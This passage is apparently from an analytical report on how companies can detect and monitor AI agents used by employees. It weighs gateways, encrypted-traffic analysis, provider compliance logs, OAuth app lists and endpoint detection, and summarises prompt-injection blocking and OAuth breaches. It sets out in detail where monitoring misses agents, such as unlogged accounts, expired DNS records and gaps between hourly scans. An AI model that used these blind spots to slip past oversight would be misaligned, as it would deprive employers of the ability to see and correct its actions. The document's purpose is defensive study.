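Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) argue in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that network rules would be too coarse even if all traffic passed through the gateway. A gateway can permit or refuse a route to a service, but the company usually needs to decide something narrower, such as whether the agent may email a particular person, move a particular amount of money or read a particular class of record. Those details are in the body of the request.

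This was also true of ordinary software, but a programmer could read its code and list the calls it might make. With an agent, the model picks the action and fills in the details during the task. Oswal and Cadeddu conclude that nobody can write a complete list of permitted operations beforehand.

The objection is strong against rules based only on a destination, but weaker against an AI gateway that reads the details of each tool call. If an agent asks to pay £40,000 to a new account, a gateway that can read the amount can hold the payment, even though a £400 payment to a regular supplier would go to the same network address. Oswal and Cadeddu, who work for Aurite AI, describe their own checking system, in which the agent must ask for authorisation before an action takes effect. Customers define the actions themselves, so a company could add "refund an order" without waiting for the vendor.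 The design is in private pilots, and the paper gives no measurements of how well it works. The paper lists three drawbacks: each action waits for a check, each agent's workload needs a helper program, and a fault in the checking system stops legitimate work.

Reading the details of a request to delete supplier 2217 would not have shown that 2217 is a separate branch from which the company still buys. That information is in the company's purchase history.

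A gateway rule could block the deletion of any supplier that had received an order in the past year, but the gateway would have to look up the orders first. The accounting system already holds those orders, so the rule fits more naturally there. Inspecting parameters is good at catching obviously dangerous requests, such as a very large payment, but is much less effective when a request looks normal and the mistake depends on a fact that isn't in it.

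### What encrypted traffic gives away

CISA has suggested looking for suspicious patterns in encrypted traffic as an alternative to decrypting it. Encryption hides the words in a message but not the size, direction and timing of the data packets. Chatbots expose more information because they send their answers in small pieces as the model writes them. Each encrypted piece is as long as the original text plus a fixed amount, so an observer can work out the length of each piece from the packet sizes. Canale and Soulis cite an earlier attack that reconstructed 27 per cent of chatbot responses from these lengths.

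McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether an eavesdropper could recognise one topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, sent each version 100 times to 28 models, and mixed the resulting traffic with traffic from 11,716 unrelated questions. They scored their classifiers on a combination of precision (the share of flagged conversations that were about the topic) and recall (the share of conversations about the topic that were flagged). For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 98 per cent. Google's Gemini and Amazon's Nova models leaked less, with scores between about 71 and 84 per cent.

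The two researchers then estimated what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 were about the topic. For 17 models, an eavesdropper could avoid false alarms entirely, but would catch only 5 to 20 per cent of the conversations on the topic. That may be enough for a government looking for a few people to investigate, but not for an employer who wants to know about every such conversation. Some providers have added partial countermeasures since the tests, so the scores may be lower today.

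Agents leave more distinctive traffic than chatbots because they pause for tools and send different kinds of files. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, built AgentPrint to exploit this. It achieved an F1 score of 0.866 at identifying which of 50 agents had produced a sample of traffic, and 0.924 at sorting traffic into five types of agent behaviour. F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1.

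These results come from a favourable setting, because the researchers chose prompts that would trigger each agent's special function and every sample came from one of the 50 agents. Still, the median score stayed above 0.80 when they included agents that the system hadn't encountered before.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, found a larger drop in accuracy when conditions changed. Their classifiers were 97.7 per cent accurate at identifying which of ten models was responding, 76.7 per cent for which of six types of prompt a user had sent, and up to 90.7 per cent for which of ten types of task a team of agents was doing. Accuracy in identifying the agents' task fell from 83 to 52 per cent when the team coordinated its work in a different pattern from the one in the training data. That is far better than the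 10 per cent expected from guessing, but a company could hardly rely on it.

The closest match to an employer's problem is a dataset from Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*. They recorded 3,114 agent runs covering 20 tasks and tried 13 existing methods of traffic analysis. The best method was right 72.7 per cent of the time about which of five broad kinds of work the agent was doing. Individual steps, such as searching the web or writing code, were harder to recognise. The researchers sorted these steps into 47 groups and tried eight methods, which were right between 35.5 and 46.2 per cent of the time. The methods did best on common steps and often missed rare ones.

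Seven of the 13 methods caught fewer than half of the malicious runs, although all 13 were more than 90 per cent accurate overall. The test contained 189 harmless runs and only 20 malicious ones, so a program that labelled everything harmless would have been 90.4 per cent accurate. Four of the seven caught nearly all the attacks on websites but none of the runs in which an agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape a restricted environment. Writing malicious code produces much the same traffic as writing any other code, so it is harder to detect than an attack on a website, which produces unusual traffic.

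Some methods did much better. Deep Fingerprinting, for example, caught 85 per cent of the malicious runs and raised false alarms on 1.1 per cent of the harmless ones. But if one run in a thousand were malicious, at those rates it would raise about 13 false alarms for each malicious run it caught.

A real gateway would have the network addresses that Li and colleagues removed from their data, so it could see that the analyst's laptop was exchanging data with the accounting system. But deleting a true duplicate and deleting a branch that the company still uses would produce requests of about the same size, sent to the same place at the same pace. A better classifier couldn't tell the two deletions apart, because the traffic contains no difference for it to learn.

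### From a probability to a person

Traffic analysis "answers with a probability, not with a process and a user", as Canale and Soulis put it. Suppose a system like AgentPrint identifies traffic from one laptop as probably coming from a particular agent. AgentPrint's F1 score of 0.866 measures its performance across a whole test, not the chance that this identification is right. If almost nobody in the office uses that agent, most of the system's identifications of it could be wrong.

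A correct identification would still point only to a device. The company would need login records to link the device to the analyst, and those records wouldn't show whether the analyst was working at the time or the agent was running alone. The traffic pattern also wouldn't show which records the agent deleted, or whether the accounting system carried out the requests. Anyone disciplining the analyst or answering a supplier's complaint would need to know these things.

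Decrypted traffic is much better evidence than a pattern in encrypted traffic, because it contains the request and the accounting system's reply. The pattern is mainly useful as a reason to check the accounting system's own audit log. An employer can also learn things from it that are unrelated to the investigation. Zhang and colleagues used people's patterns of agent use to guess which of 12 broad occupational groups they belonged to, and the right group was among the top three guesses for 69.1 per cent of 49 real participants.

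### What better gateways can fix

Companies that sell gateways have answers to several of these objections. The simplest is the forwarding program, which covers work at home on devices that the employer manages. It doesn't cover personal phones, local models or tasks in a provider's cloud. The program could also report which application opened each connection, but the employer would then be monitoring the device as well as the network.

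A company can also force agents through an AI gateway, which can record which approved agent made a call. The analyst's script has no credential for the gateway, so its calls fail. This largely solves the problem of the unknown program, and refusing unlisted services handles gaps in the catalogue. Both measures work only if traffic passes through the company's controls, so laptops at home still need the forwarding program.

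Neither measure covers an agent that works from a provider's cloud. Mehta, the chief technology officer of the security company Cequence, proposes putting the gateway in front of a company's applications instead. Agents may run on a laptop, in the company's own cloud account or on Anthropic's servers, but they all have to send requests to an application before they can change anything in it. A gateway there can log or stop those requests wherever they come from. Cequence sells such a gateway, and Mehta gives no test results.

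The reasoning is sound for applications the company controls access to. It answers the objections about home working and cloud-run agents, and the gateway would catch an agent with a local model as soon as the agent contacted the application. An accounting system rented from another firm is harder to cover, because that firm would have to refuse requests that hadn't come through the gateway. The gateway would still miss changes to files on the analyst's laptop, since they involve no request to a company application.

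With the accounting firm's cooperation, Mehta's gateway could have logged all 40 deletions and stopped the agent after the first few. It could also have read the record numbers, but those wouldn't have shown why the agent treated the records as duplicates. To find that out, the company would need records from the AI provider and from the firm whose agent made the comparison.

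## Relying on providers' logs and connected-app records

An AI provider receives the same prompts and tool results whether the employee works in the office or at home, and even when the agent runs in the provider's cloud with no company device online. Supporters of provider logs therefore prefer to ask for those records, which is also a form of agentless monitoring, instead of trying to capture the traffic.

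The AI product can supply session transcripts, which the company fetches from the provider, and a stream of events that the application exports as it runs. Services such as Google Workspace keep a list of the outside apps that employees have given access to company mail, files or code.

### Session transcripts

Anthropic and OpenAI each offer a compliance interface that lets a customer's software fetch records of what employees did with the product. Legal teams use these interfaces to collect evidence for lawsuits, and security teams use them to look for leaked data.

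According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*, the Primary Owner, a senior administrator, has to switch on the interface for Claude. An owner then creates an access key, which the company's software uses to request a list of sessions with the user, product and times of each. The software can then request selected transcripts. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* says a transcript contains the user's prompts, Claude's replies, and the tool calls with their results. New sessions typically appear within minutes.

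If the analyst had used Cowork under a company Enterprise account, a reviewer could read the request to merge duplicates, the text the agent took from the spreadsheet, the list of pairs the cloud-hosted agent returned, and the 40 calls to the deletion tool. Cowork labels each MCP call with its server and tool names, so the reviewer could search for the deletions directly. The transcript would include them even if they went through a remote connector, which the company's gateway cannot monitor.

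The transcript would not include Claude's thinking, the text the model writes before it acts, which is the most likely place to find out why the agent accepted the 40 pairs. By default, the interface cuts off each tool input, and each piece of text in a tool result, at 10,000 bytes. If a pair of supplier records took up 200 bytes, the reviewer would see only the first 50 pairs and would have to request the longer version, which can run to about a megabyte. The transcript would include the answer from the other firm's agent but none of the steps behind it.

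Anthropic builds the transcripts of laptop sessions from the requests that reach its servers. It says the transcripts show what Claude received and returned, "not what occurred on the device". If the agent ran a script that changed a hundred files, the transcript would contain the command and any output the script returned.

### Events from the application

OpenTelemetry is an open standard that programs use to report what they are doing. The application continuously sends records to a collector, a program that the company runs to receive them, whereas a compliance interface provides records when the company requests them.

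According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, Cowork sends no events until an administrator enters the collector's address. It then sends one for each prompt, each request to the model and each tool call. Events from the same prompt share an identifier, so a security team could tie all 40 deletions to the analyst's one request. For work on a laptop, the application normally sends the events itself. For work in the cloud, Anthropic's servers send them, so the company has to make its collector reachable from the public internet, as Anthropic notes in its technical reference.

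The events also record whether the user approved each tool action, rejected it, or let it go ahead under existing permissions. This would matter in the supplier case, where it is unclear whether the analyst had a chance to stop the deletions.

Current versions of Cowork log the text of prompts and replies, the inputs to tools, and the names of MCP servers and their tools only if the company turns on content capture through its device-management software. A team that kept the defaults might see 40 successful tool calls without learning that they were deletions. Sessions that employees start on the web or a phone, and scheduled tasks in the cloud, don't send content even when the setting is on.

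| In the supplier case | Session transcript | Exported events, default settings |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst's request | Full text | The time of the prompt, without its text |
| The list of pairs | Text, up to the size limit | A successful tool call |
| The 40 deletions | 40 calls, with the record numbers | 40 calls, without the record numbers |
| The analyst's approval | No separate entry | Approved, rejected or automatic |
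| How long the record lasts | Six years by default for work on a laptop | As long as the company chooses |

Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* warns that the event stream "doesn't replace audit logging for compliance purposes". For part of 2026, though, the stream was the only central record of Cowork's activity that customers could get.

### The months without Cowork transcripts

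Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview on 12 January 2026, at first only for individual subscribers with Macs, according to its *Release notes*. By late March it was also available on company plans, but audit logs, the Compliance API and data exports excluded Cowork activity, according to an archived copy of Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* dated 27 March. Conversation history was stored on each employee's computer, and administrators could not export it centrally. Anthropic advised organisations that needed audit trails not to enable Cowork for regulated workloads.

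According to MintMCP's *Claude Cowork Audit Logging Gap* (2026), an auditor who asked which files the agent had opened would get only token counts and session times. If a malicious document had tricked the agent into sending data out, the company could not have worked out which files were involved. MintMCP, which sells a gateway as a partial substitute, called the gap "an architectural limitation, not a configuration issue". Customers had no setting that would close it, but Anthropic closed most of it within five months.

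Companies could use the general release of Anthropic's Cowork for four months before they could fetch transcripts of what it did on employees' own machines. Anthropic made Cowork available on all paid plans on 9 April, with new telemetry on tool calls, approvals, and the files that Cowork read or changed, according to its *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*. On 7 July it began extending Cowork to the web and phones. The Compliance API started returning transcripts of those cloud sessions on 3 August, in beta, and transcripts of Cowork and Claude Code sessions on employees' own machines on 11 August. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* give both dates and record the end of the beta on 26 August.

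Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* said the extension "closes a gap". The beta still excluded Claude Code on the web, Claude Code used through Anthropic's developer platform, and sessions run through cloud services that resell Claude (Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry).

Those exclusions remain in December 2026. Anthropic also leaves out laptop sessions under a zero-data-retention arrangement, in which it agrees not to keep the content. Other coverage has grown since the spring, so an administrator who last checked then would have outdated information. According to Anthropic, the Microsoft 365 add-ins came out of beta on 24 September, and chats from the new product that merges Cowork with ordinary chat were added in beta on 8 October. The August announcement did not cover every way of running Claude Code.

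### OpenAI's logs

OpenAI's interface is older. *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) announced it in July 2024 as a time-stamped record of conversations, uploaded files and other workspace data. In December 2025 OpenAI began supplying records as read-only log files for customers to download, each covering a set period. It also added logs for Codex, its coding agent.

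These logs now cover agents in some detail. Elastic, which makes log-search software, says it can collect Codex prompts, responses and tool calls, as well as the runs and connector calls of Workspace Agents. When an agent runs in OpenAI's cloud, an organisation may have no device to monitor. Speakeasy's *OpenAI Compliance Logs* notes that Codex tasks on the web send no telemetry from a laptop, so OpenAI's feed is Speakeasy's only source of data on their usage.

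OpenAI's exclusions resemble Anthropic's. Codex sessions that sign in with an API key do not appear in the compliance exports (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Governance APIs*). Programmers often use these keys for automated jobs, which a person is least likely to be watching. Enkrypt AI, a security vendor that reads the logs, says they also don't cover applications a company builds on OpenAI's developer platform.

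The biggest difference is how long the records last. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* says logs are kept for 30 days and tells customers to download them continuously if they want to keep them longer. If a supplier complained about an unpaid invoice six weeks after the deletions, a company that hadn't downloaded the logs would have no record of them. Anthropic keeps laptop transcripts for six years unless the customer sets another period. Its cloud sessions have no default retention period, and a session that Claude started from a chat is deleted when the employee deletes that chat.

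A company that uses both products also has to handle two formats. Anthropic returns sessions on request, while OpenAI supplies files to download. OpenAI also changed its format in 2026, introducing new conversation logs on 5 March and removing the old route on 5 June, which gave customers three months to adapt their software. OpenAI names only one partner, the legal-software company Relativity, as supporting the new logs, although Elastic's documentation also includes conversation messages. A search that works for one Anthropic product can fail for another. Claude Science, Anthropic's research application, calls outside tools from inside a block of code, so a reviewer who searched by tool name would miss those calls.

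Many security companies sell products that gather these records in one place. Cloudflare and Cato Networks, which also sell network gateways, are on Anthropic's list of integrations, so a customer may be able to use both approaches.

### Accounts and periods with no record

The greatest weakness of provider logs is that they cover only accounts the company manages. If the analyst had used a personal account, the logs would contain no record of it. Most unapproved use would be missing for the same reason.

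Even a paid account does not always give the organisation a full record. Anthropic offers transcripts on its Enterprise plan but not on Team, its plan for smaller organisations. Team customers can export events only after an owner sets that up, whereas Cowork's cloud sessions are on by default for them. If the analyst had written a script that called Claude through the company's own developer account, the Compliance API would show that someone had created the API key, but not what the script sent.

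Tenant restrictions can push employees towards the company's account, but they require the TLS inspection that companies may have hoped to avoid by relying on provider logs.

The record may also begin too late, because Anthropic captures laptop sessions and administrative events only while the Compliance API is on. In a course for administrators, Anthropic warns that nobody can fill the gap afterwards. A company that switched the API on after finding the deletions would have no transcript of the session that caused them. Anthropic also says in the course that "a record no one reviews isn't actually a control", and this applies to every log.

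Even prompt review happens after the event, and an agent can delete 40 records before a transcript appears. In August 2026 Anthropic added an earlier check, *Inference hooks* (2026), which holds each prompt and tool result until a server chosen by the customer allows or refuses it. The feature came out of beta on 20 October. It examines what goes into the model, so it can keep suppliers' bank details away from Claude, but it doesn't examine a deletion before the agent sends it. If the agent deleted records one at a time, though, each result would pass through the hook, and a server that counted them could stop the job after the first few deletions.

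### Evidence from the product's supplier

If the company blamed Claude for the lost records, Anthropic would have an interest in the dispute and also hold the transcript. The transcript might still be accurate, but the company can't inspect the systems that produced it.

Anthropic is fairly candid in its documentation about what a transcript can establish. Missing messages are labelled `not_captured`, which Anthropic says does not prove that no record exists, because the label also covers content that its policies withhold. Other messages come from the application's copy of the conversation, and Anthropic marks those it could not match to a reply it had captured. A reviewer can therefore tell which messages Anthropic has verified, but has to rely on Anthropic's explanation of why others are missing.

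The accounting system's audit log is a useful check on the transcript because another firm keeps it. If the transcript records 40 deletion calls, the log should contain 40 matching entries. If it does, the company can be fairly confident about what happened, though the logs may not settle who is responsible.

### Apps with access to company accounts

Many small AI tools have no compliance interface, and the company may not know that anyone uses them. They can still leave a record when they request access to company data. When an employee connects an AI note-taker to a work Google account, Google issues the app an access token through OAuth, a standard that most large services use. The administrator can then find the app in a list of all apps with access to the company's accounts.

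BeyondMachines' *Vercel Discloses Internal System Breach Following Third-Party OAuth Compromise* explains that Google administrators can open the list of apps in their console, filter it by the app's ID, and revoke the app's access if it appears. They don't need to inspect traffic to do this, and the check works just as well if the employee connected the app from a phone at home.

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, had a breach of this kind in April 2026. According to Trend Micro, it began around February, when malware infected Context.ai, an AI tool maker, and attackers obtained access tokens for its users' Google accounts. One of those users worked at Vercel. Field Effect reports that the employee had independently signed up for Context.ai's consumer product with company credentials and approved "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a business customer of Context.ai. The attackers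 appear to have used the token to enter the employee's Google account, and from there they reached Vercel's internal systems.

Vercel (2026) first identified "a limited subset of customers" whose stored settings the attackers had exposed. It later widened its review but has not published the number of customers affected. Vercel says it finished its remedial work and closed the incident on 16 October. The use of Context.ai was shadow AI in the strict sense, and no AI provider's compliance interface would have revealed it, because Vercel had no business account with Context.ai. Google's list of connected apps could have revealed it if someone had checked the list and recognised the name as a risk.

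The Salesloft Drift breach affected far more organisations. Drift is an AI chatbot for sales teams, and its customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their own customer records. Between 8 and 18 August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to export large volumes of data from those Salesforce accounts, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. Austin Larsen, an analyst at the group, told CyberScoop that it knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations* reports that on 9 August the attackers also opened a small number of Google mailboxes connected to Drift.

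A list of connected apps would have been much less help as a warning in this case. Drift was a well-known business product, and an administrator who saw it on the list would have had little reason to remove it. The thieves began with genuine tokens, which gave them access that customers had knowingly granted. The list was more useful afterwards, when Google advised organisations to check every service they had connected to Drift and replace the credentials. A company without a list would have had to find those connections first.

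The inventory also misses agents that need no new access grant. Claude in Chrome, for example, works inside the employee's browser, and Anthropic says its traffic appears to websites to come from the employee's device. If the analyst was already signed in to the accounting system, an agent like this could delete suppliers without requesting a token, so no new app would appear on any list.

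## Watching the device

An agent that works inside an employee's browser may never appear on a list of connected apps, but it still runs on the employee's laptop. Shteinberg (2026) makes Microsoft's case for monitoring the device in *The next frontier in endpoint security*, arguing that agents "run as ordinary processes" and that most security teams can't see what they do.

Windows keeps a table of processes (running programs) that records the user account and parent process of each. It also keeps a table of network connections that records which process owns each one. A monitoring client can combine the two tables to identify which program opened a connection and under whose account.

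In the supplier case, the laptop's tables could show whether a connection to the accounting system came from the browser or from an MCP server that the desktop agent had started. A gateway can't distinguish the two without decryption. A connection from the MCP server would be good evidence that the agent sent the deletions, even though the agent and the browser both ran under the analyst's account. A monitoring client also keeps working when the laptop is at home, and it can detect a local model that never contacts an outside provider.

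### Inventories, event logs and browsers

Canale and Soulis sort the evidence on a Windows laptop into six layers: the program's identity, the other programs it starts, its connections, its installation records, its settings, and the history Windows keeps of past use. Claude Code left evidence in all six on one author's workstation. A short Python script that did much the same things left evidence in only two: it had connected to Anthropic and started a shell, the program that carries out typed commands.

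A software inventory relies mainly on installation records. Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, now has one for agents on managed Windows devices. According to *Microsoft Intune Adds Local AI Agent Inventory*, it records each agent's publisher, installation method and location, and whether it belongs to one user or the whole machine. An inventory can find a commercial desktop agent even when nobody is using it, but it doesn't record what the agent did, and it has no entry for an agent that runs as a Python script. Some tools search more widely, such as the open-source scanner in PyPI's *agent discover scanner*, which also looks for AI programming packages, editor extensions and live connections. A package for calling models suggests someone may be building an agent, though a simple chatbot could use the same package.

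Continuous telemetry records events as they happen. Sysmon, a Windows logging tool from Microsoft, can log each new process, network connection and DNS lookup, along with the process responsible. A security team could write a rule that alerts them when a process looks up an AI provider's address and then starts a shell. Canale and Soulis expect this to catch agents that run for only a few seconds, but they didn't test it. The company would have to collect and store a large volume of events from every laptop, and those events wouldn't show which MCP servers an employee had configured.

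Process records are much less useful for work inside a browser, because they don't show what an employee types into a chatbot or which button an AI extension clicks. An employer can install its own extension, which reads pages after the browser has decrypted them and so doesn't need TLS inspection. It can also require a managed browser, whose settings and extensions it controls. PointGuard AI's *Discover AI agents at the endpoint* describes a managed browser plugin as an alternative to device software or a connection to Intune.

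A browser extension is a sensible way to watch chatbots, and perhaps agents such as Claude in Chrome that act on web pages. If such an agent had deleted the suppliers through the accounting system's website, an extension could have recorded the deletions, though it might not have been able to tell the agent's clicks from the analyst's. It wouldn't have detected anything a desktop agent did outside the browser.

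### Microsoft Defender's list of agents

Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a security product for company devices, now looks for agents by name. Microsoft (2026) announced on 1 May that discovery on Windows would start with one agent, OpenClaw. A month later, Shteinberg counted more than 20 types on Windows and macOS, and by 30 June Microsoft (2026) listed more than 25 types of agents and MCP servers. The list includes coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, the ChatGPT and Claude desktop applications, AI code editors, and Ollama's desktop program for local models.

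Microsoft counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent, so if a programmer runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop, Defender lists it once. The entry shows the user, the device and the date Defender first detected the agent. According to Microsoft's instructions from June, it also shows any MCP servers Defender has found and whether the agent approves its own actions automatically. In the supplier case, the approval setting could help explain why nobody checked the 40 pairs, but the entry wouldn't show the deletions.

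Another feature, runtime protection, works while the agent is running. It uses *hooks*, points at which an agent passes information to another program and lets that program intervene. There, Defender inspects the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs, and each call's result. Microsoft designed the feature to detect prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Defender can block the action or only raise an alert.

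In June this protection covered two coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's command-line tool. Miller (2026), in *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint*, called this range "narrow but important". According to Microsoft's *defender news*, Microsoft made the protection generally available on Windows in November, with OpenClaw and the chat function of ChatGPT's desktop app among the supported agents.

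Runtime protection would probably not have saved the supplier records. The analyst's agent deleted them because it had accepted a bad list of duplicates, not because anyone had attacked it. Defender would have found no malicious instruction to block, even if it had inspected all 40 deletion calls.

Discovery also covers only agents on Microsoft's list. Canale and Soulis know of no documented Microsoft method for finding an agent that isn't a product, such as the analyst's own script. A detector that looked for suspicious behaviour would be appealing because it would not need a list.

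### Behavioural twins

Canale and Soulis argue that no rule based on behaviour alone can separate agents from ordinary software. This would include a simple rule that flags any program that keeps a connection to a remote service and runs commands between messages, as agents do.

Everything a detector can observe about a running program *p* is either identity or behaviour. Identity, ι(*p*), consists of names and addresses, such as the program's publisher and the services it contacts. Behaviour, β(*p*), is everything else, including the kinds of process the program starts and the number, timing and size of its connections. Two programs *a* and *b* are *behavioural twins* if β(*a*) = β(*b*) but ι(*a*) ≠ ι(*b*). A detector *f* that uses only behaviour receives the same input for both, so *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*). If *a* is an agent and *b* is not, the detector must either miss *a* or wrongly flag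 *b*.

For example, a script might contact Claude every five seconds and send commands to a shell. If it contacted a public index of Python packages instead, it would be ordinary automation, but it would still start the same processes and make connections at the same times.

Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the logic is trivial, so the practical question is how often other programs behave almost like the ones a behavioural rule is meant to catch. Such programs are common on a programmer's laptop. The command `npm install`, which installs JavaScript packages, downloads files over an encrypted connection and can run their set-up scripts through a shell. Code editors also keep connections open and run commands. A finance analyst's laptop probably has fewer such programs, so the rule might cause fewer false alarms there.

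The paper acknowledges that although exact twins exist, real agents and real automation usually differ in finer details. For instance, a model's reply arrives in small pieces, and an agent tends to run its next command just after the reply ends. A detector could use those details, and the twin argument doesn't rule that out.

*AgentSight* (2025) describes a system that captures decrypted prompts and replies on the machine, records what programs do next, and links the two by parent process, timing and matching text. For example, if a reply mentions a file and a child process opens that file moments later, the system connects the two events. A package index doesn't normally reply with the next command to run, so this method could distinguish agents from many programs that otherwise look like them. Unlike checking the name of the service, it involves reading what employees ask the model.

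Canale and Soulis's program, Agent Detector, first looks for a process that contacts a model, then checks whether that process has started a shell. It also checks settings, installation records and history. When it finds an agent, it notifies the user instead of blocking the agent.

### The Agent Detector trial

Canale and Soulis tested the program on one Windows workstation with 12 synthetic agents, three AI components and nine benign workloads. They repeated the whole set five times.

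Most of the synthetic agents kept a connection open to a real AI service and sent it a request every five seconds. The requests contained an invalid key, so no model replied. Most also kept a shell open and sent it a harmless command each time they made a request. The set included an agent that used a local server in place of an outside model, one that started an MCP server, one that drove a browser, and one that repeatedly closed its connection.

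The AI components, which aren't agents by themselves, were an MCP server, a program that loaded a module named like those used to run local models, and a script that called Anthropic's service but had no tools. Three of the benign workloads were behavioural twins, which ran the agents' scripts against two package indexes and a Microsoft service. Five were ordinary programming jobs, such as installing packages or building an application. The last was a script that inherited an AI-related setting but never contacted a model.

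The researchers compared Agent Detector with two behavioural rules. The narrow rule flagged an interpreter, such as Python, if it had an encrypted web connection and had started a shell. The broad rule applied the same test to every program. They also tried a check that looked only for the file names of known AI tools. The table includes a detection if it occurred in at least three of the five runs under an ordinary user account.

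| Method | Agents detected, out of 12 | AI components flagged, out of 3 | Benign workloads wrongly flagged, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Detector | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Narrow behavioural rule | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Broad behavioural rule | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Names of known tools | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and `npm install`. They missed the agent that had a local server but no outside connection, and the agent that drove a browser but had no shell. Among the workstation's own programs, the broad rule correctly flagged Claude Code but also flagged a code editor and Windows Explorer.

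Agent Detector's perfect score overstates its reliability, as its developers acknowledge. It detected two of the 12 agents in only three of the five runs. The developers had also corrected the program after earlier versions failed on the same test. One version wrongly flagged the script with the inherited setting, and the next missed every agent whose provider used a shared content-delivery network. The test therefore confirms that the corrections work on those cases, but it doesn't measure how the program would handle new ones.

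The sample is also small. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Agent Detector's detection rate is 74 to 100 per cent, which overlaps with those for the narrow rule (43 to 95 per cent) and the broad rule (52 to 98 per cent). The false-alarm results depend on how many twins the researchers chose to include. When they repeated the test with administrator rights, Agent Detector found 11 agents and again flagged no benign workload, but it missed the intermittent agent in all five runs.

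The trial is therefore decent evidence that simple behavioural rules fail to distinguish agents from their twins, and that the name of the service can separate them, but it is weak evidence of how well Agent Detector would work across a company. A scan took about 0.15 seconds, which suggests that speed would not be an obstacle.

### Eight scans in a working day

In the main trial, Agent Detector began scanning within seconds after each agent started. In normal use it would scan once an hour, and much of the evidence would disappear between scans.

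When a provider shares network addresses with other services, Agent Detector identifies the provider from Windows' temporary record of DNS lookups. Canale and Soulis tested this with agents that kept connections open to four such providers for six minutes. The program could not identify any of those connections after 295 seconds, because the records had expired. The problem doesn't affect connections to Anthropic, which has its own published address range.

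The intermittent agent called Anthropic's service every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds later. The researchers scanned it 40 times at random intervals while it was working, and Agent Detector detected it only 15 times.

Suppose each scan has a one-in-three chance of detecting an agent like this, and the laptop is on for eight hourly scans. If the scans are independent, the chance that all eight miss it is (2/3)^8, or about 4 per cent. Even then, the estimate is rough, because the confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 23 to 54 per cent. The chance of eight misses could therefore be as high as 12 per cent or as low as 0.2 per cent.

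The scans are probably not independent. The one-in-three detection rate applies only while the agent is working. If the analyst uses it for one hour a day, only about one scan will fall in that hour, and the chance of missing the agent that day will be about 67 per cent. Scans on a regular schedule can also repeatedly miss an agent that runs on one. For example, a scan at half past will always miss an agent that starts on the hour and finishes in five minutes. Timing also mattered, on a smaller scale, in Canale and Soulis's trial, where detection of the intermittent agent depended on whether the third scan started before or after about the 26th second. Finally, if a scan can't identify a provider at ten o'clock, the next one may well fail at eleven for the same reason.

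These gaps mainly affect home-made scripts. A commercial desktop agent leaves installation records and settings that a scan can find at any time. Neither those records nor a running process proves that anyone was using the agent. One scan found background services for Claude Desktop and Codex that run whether or not anyone is using the application.

### A model of how unapproved tools multiply

Canale and Soulis also argue that finding agents will become more urgent, because agents can make tools. An agent can write a script, schedule a job or set up an MCP server that nobody has approved. Some of those tools might call a model and make further tools without a person asking.

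Their model tracks *X*, the number of unapproved tools that agents and their users have created. Each of the *A* employees who use an unapproved agent creates ρ tools a month. A share φ of the existing tools can create others, at a rate of σ each per month. Each month a share δ of all the tools goes out of use, because the company removes them or people abandon them. This gives:

*X* next month = (1 − δ + σφ)*X* + ρ*A*

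The product σφ is the rate at which existing tools create new ones, as a share of all tools. If it is lower than δ, the rate at which tools go out of use, the total number of tools eventually levels off at ρ*A*/(δ − σφ). If it is higher, the total grows exponentially.

In the paper's illustration, each employee creates 0.5 tools a month. With δ at 0.15 and σφ at 0.10, the net retirement rate (δ − σφ) is 0.05. The total levels off at 10 tools per employee (0.5/0.05), because the 0.5 tools each employee creates every month then replace the 5 per cent lost. If δ fell to 0.05, existing tools would add a net 5 per cent a month to the total, on top of what employees created, and the total would never level off.

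Canale and Soulis chose these figures to show how the equation behaves and did not measure them. They know of no measurement of σ, on which runaway growth depends. The figure of 10 also depends on every employee eventually using an unapproved agent. If only a fifth to a half did, a fair estimate for unapproved AI tools in general at large companies, the same formula would give two to five tools per employee.

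Exponential growth is also built into the equation. According to the paper, a real company would run into limits on computing budgets, employees' attention and the number of useful tasks. The model is a good reason to measure how fast agent-made tools create other tools, but it gives no reason yet to think any company has lost control of them.

In the model, detection affects only the removal rate, δ, because a company can't deliberately remove a tool it hasn't found. Companies can reduce the other rates by offering approved agents or limiting which MCP servers people may use.

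### Devices out of reach

Device monitoring works only where a company can install or manage software. Defender's discovery feature can find agents only on devices the company has enrolled, so it can't find one on the analyst's own computer. A company could block personal devices from the accounting system, but employees could still give company documents to an agent at home.

A virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one, causes a similar problem on company laptops because programs inside it don't appear in the laptop's own tables of processes and connections. Programmers use virtual machines for ordinary work, and the company may need a separate monitoring client inside each one.

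Device monitoring can't find agents that run entirely in a provider's cloud, because they have no process on the laptop. Microsoft is adding some of them to its inventory of local and cloud agents. A preview it announced in November covers agents built on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Gemini and Vertex AI, and Anthropic's Claude, once a customer connects those platforms. This may give a security team a single list, but the information about cloud agents comes from the platforms and has the same gaps as other provider records.

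### Keeping the catalogue current

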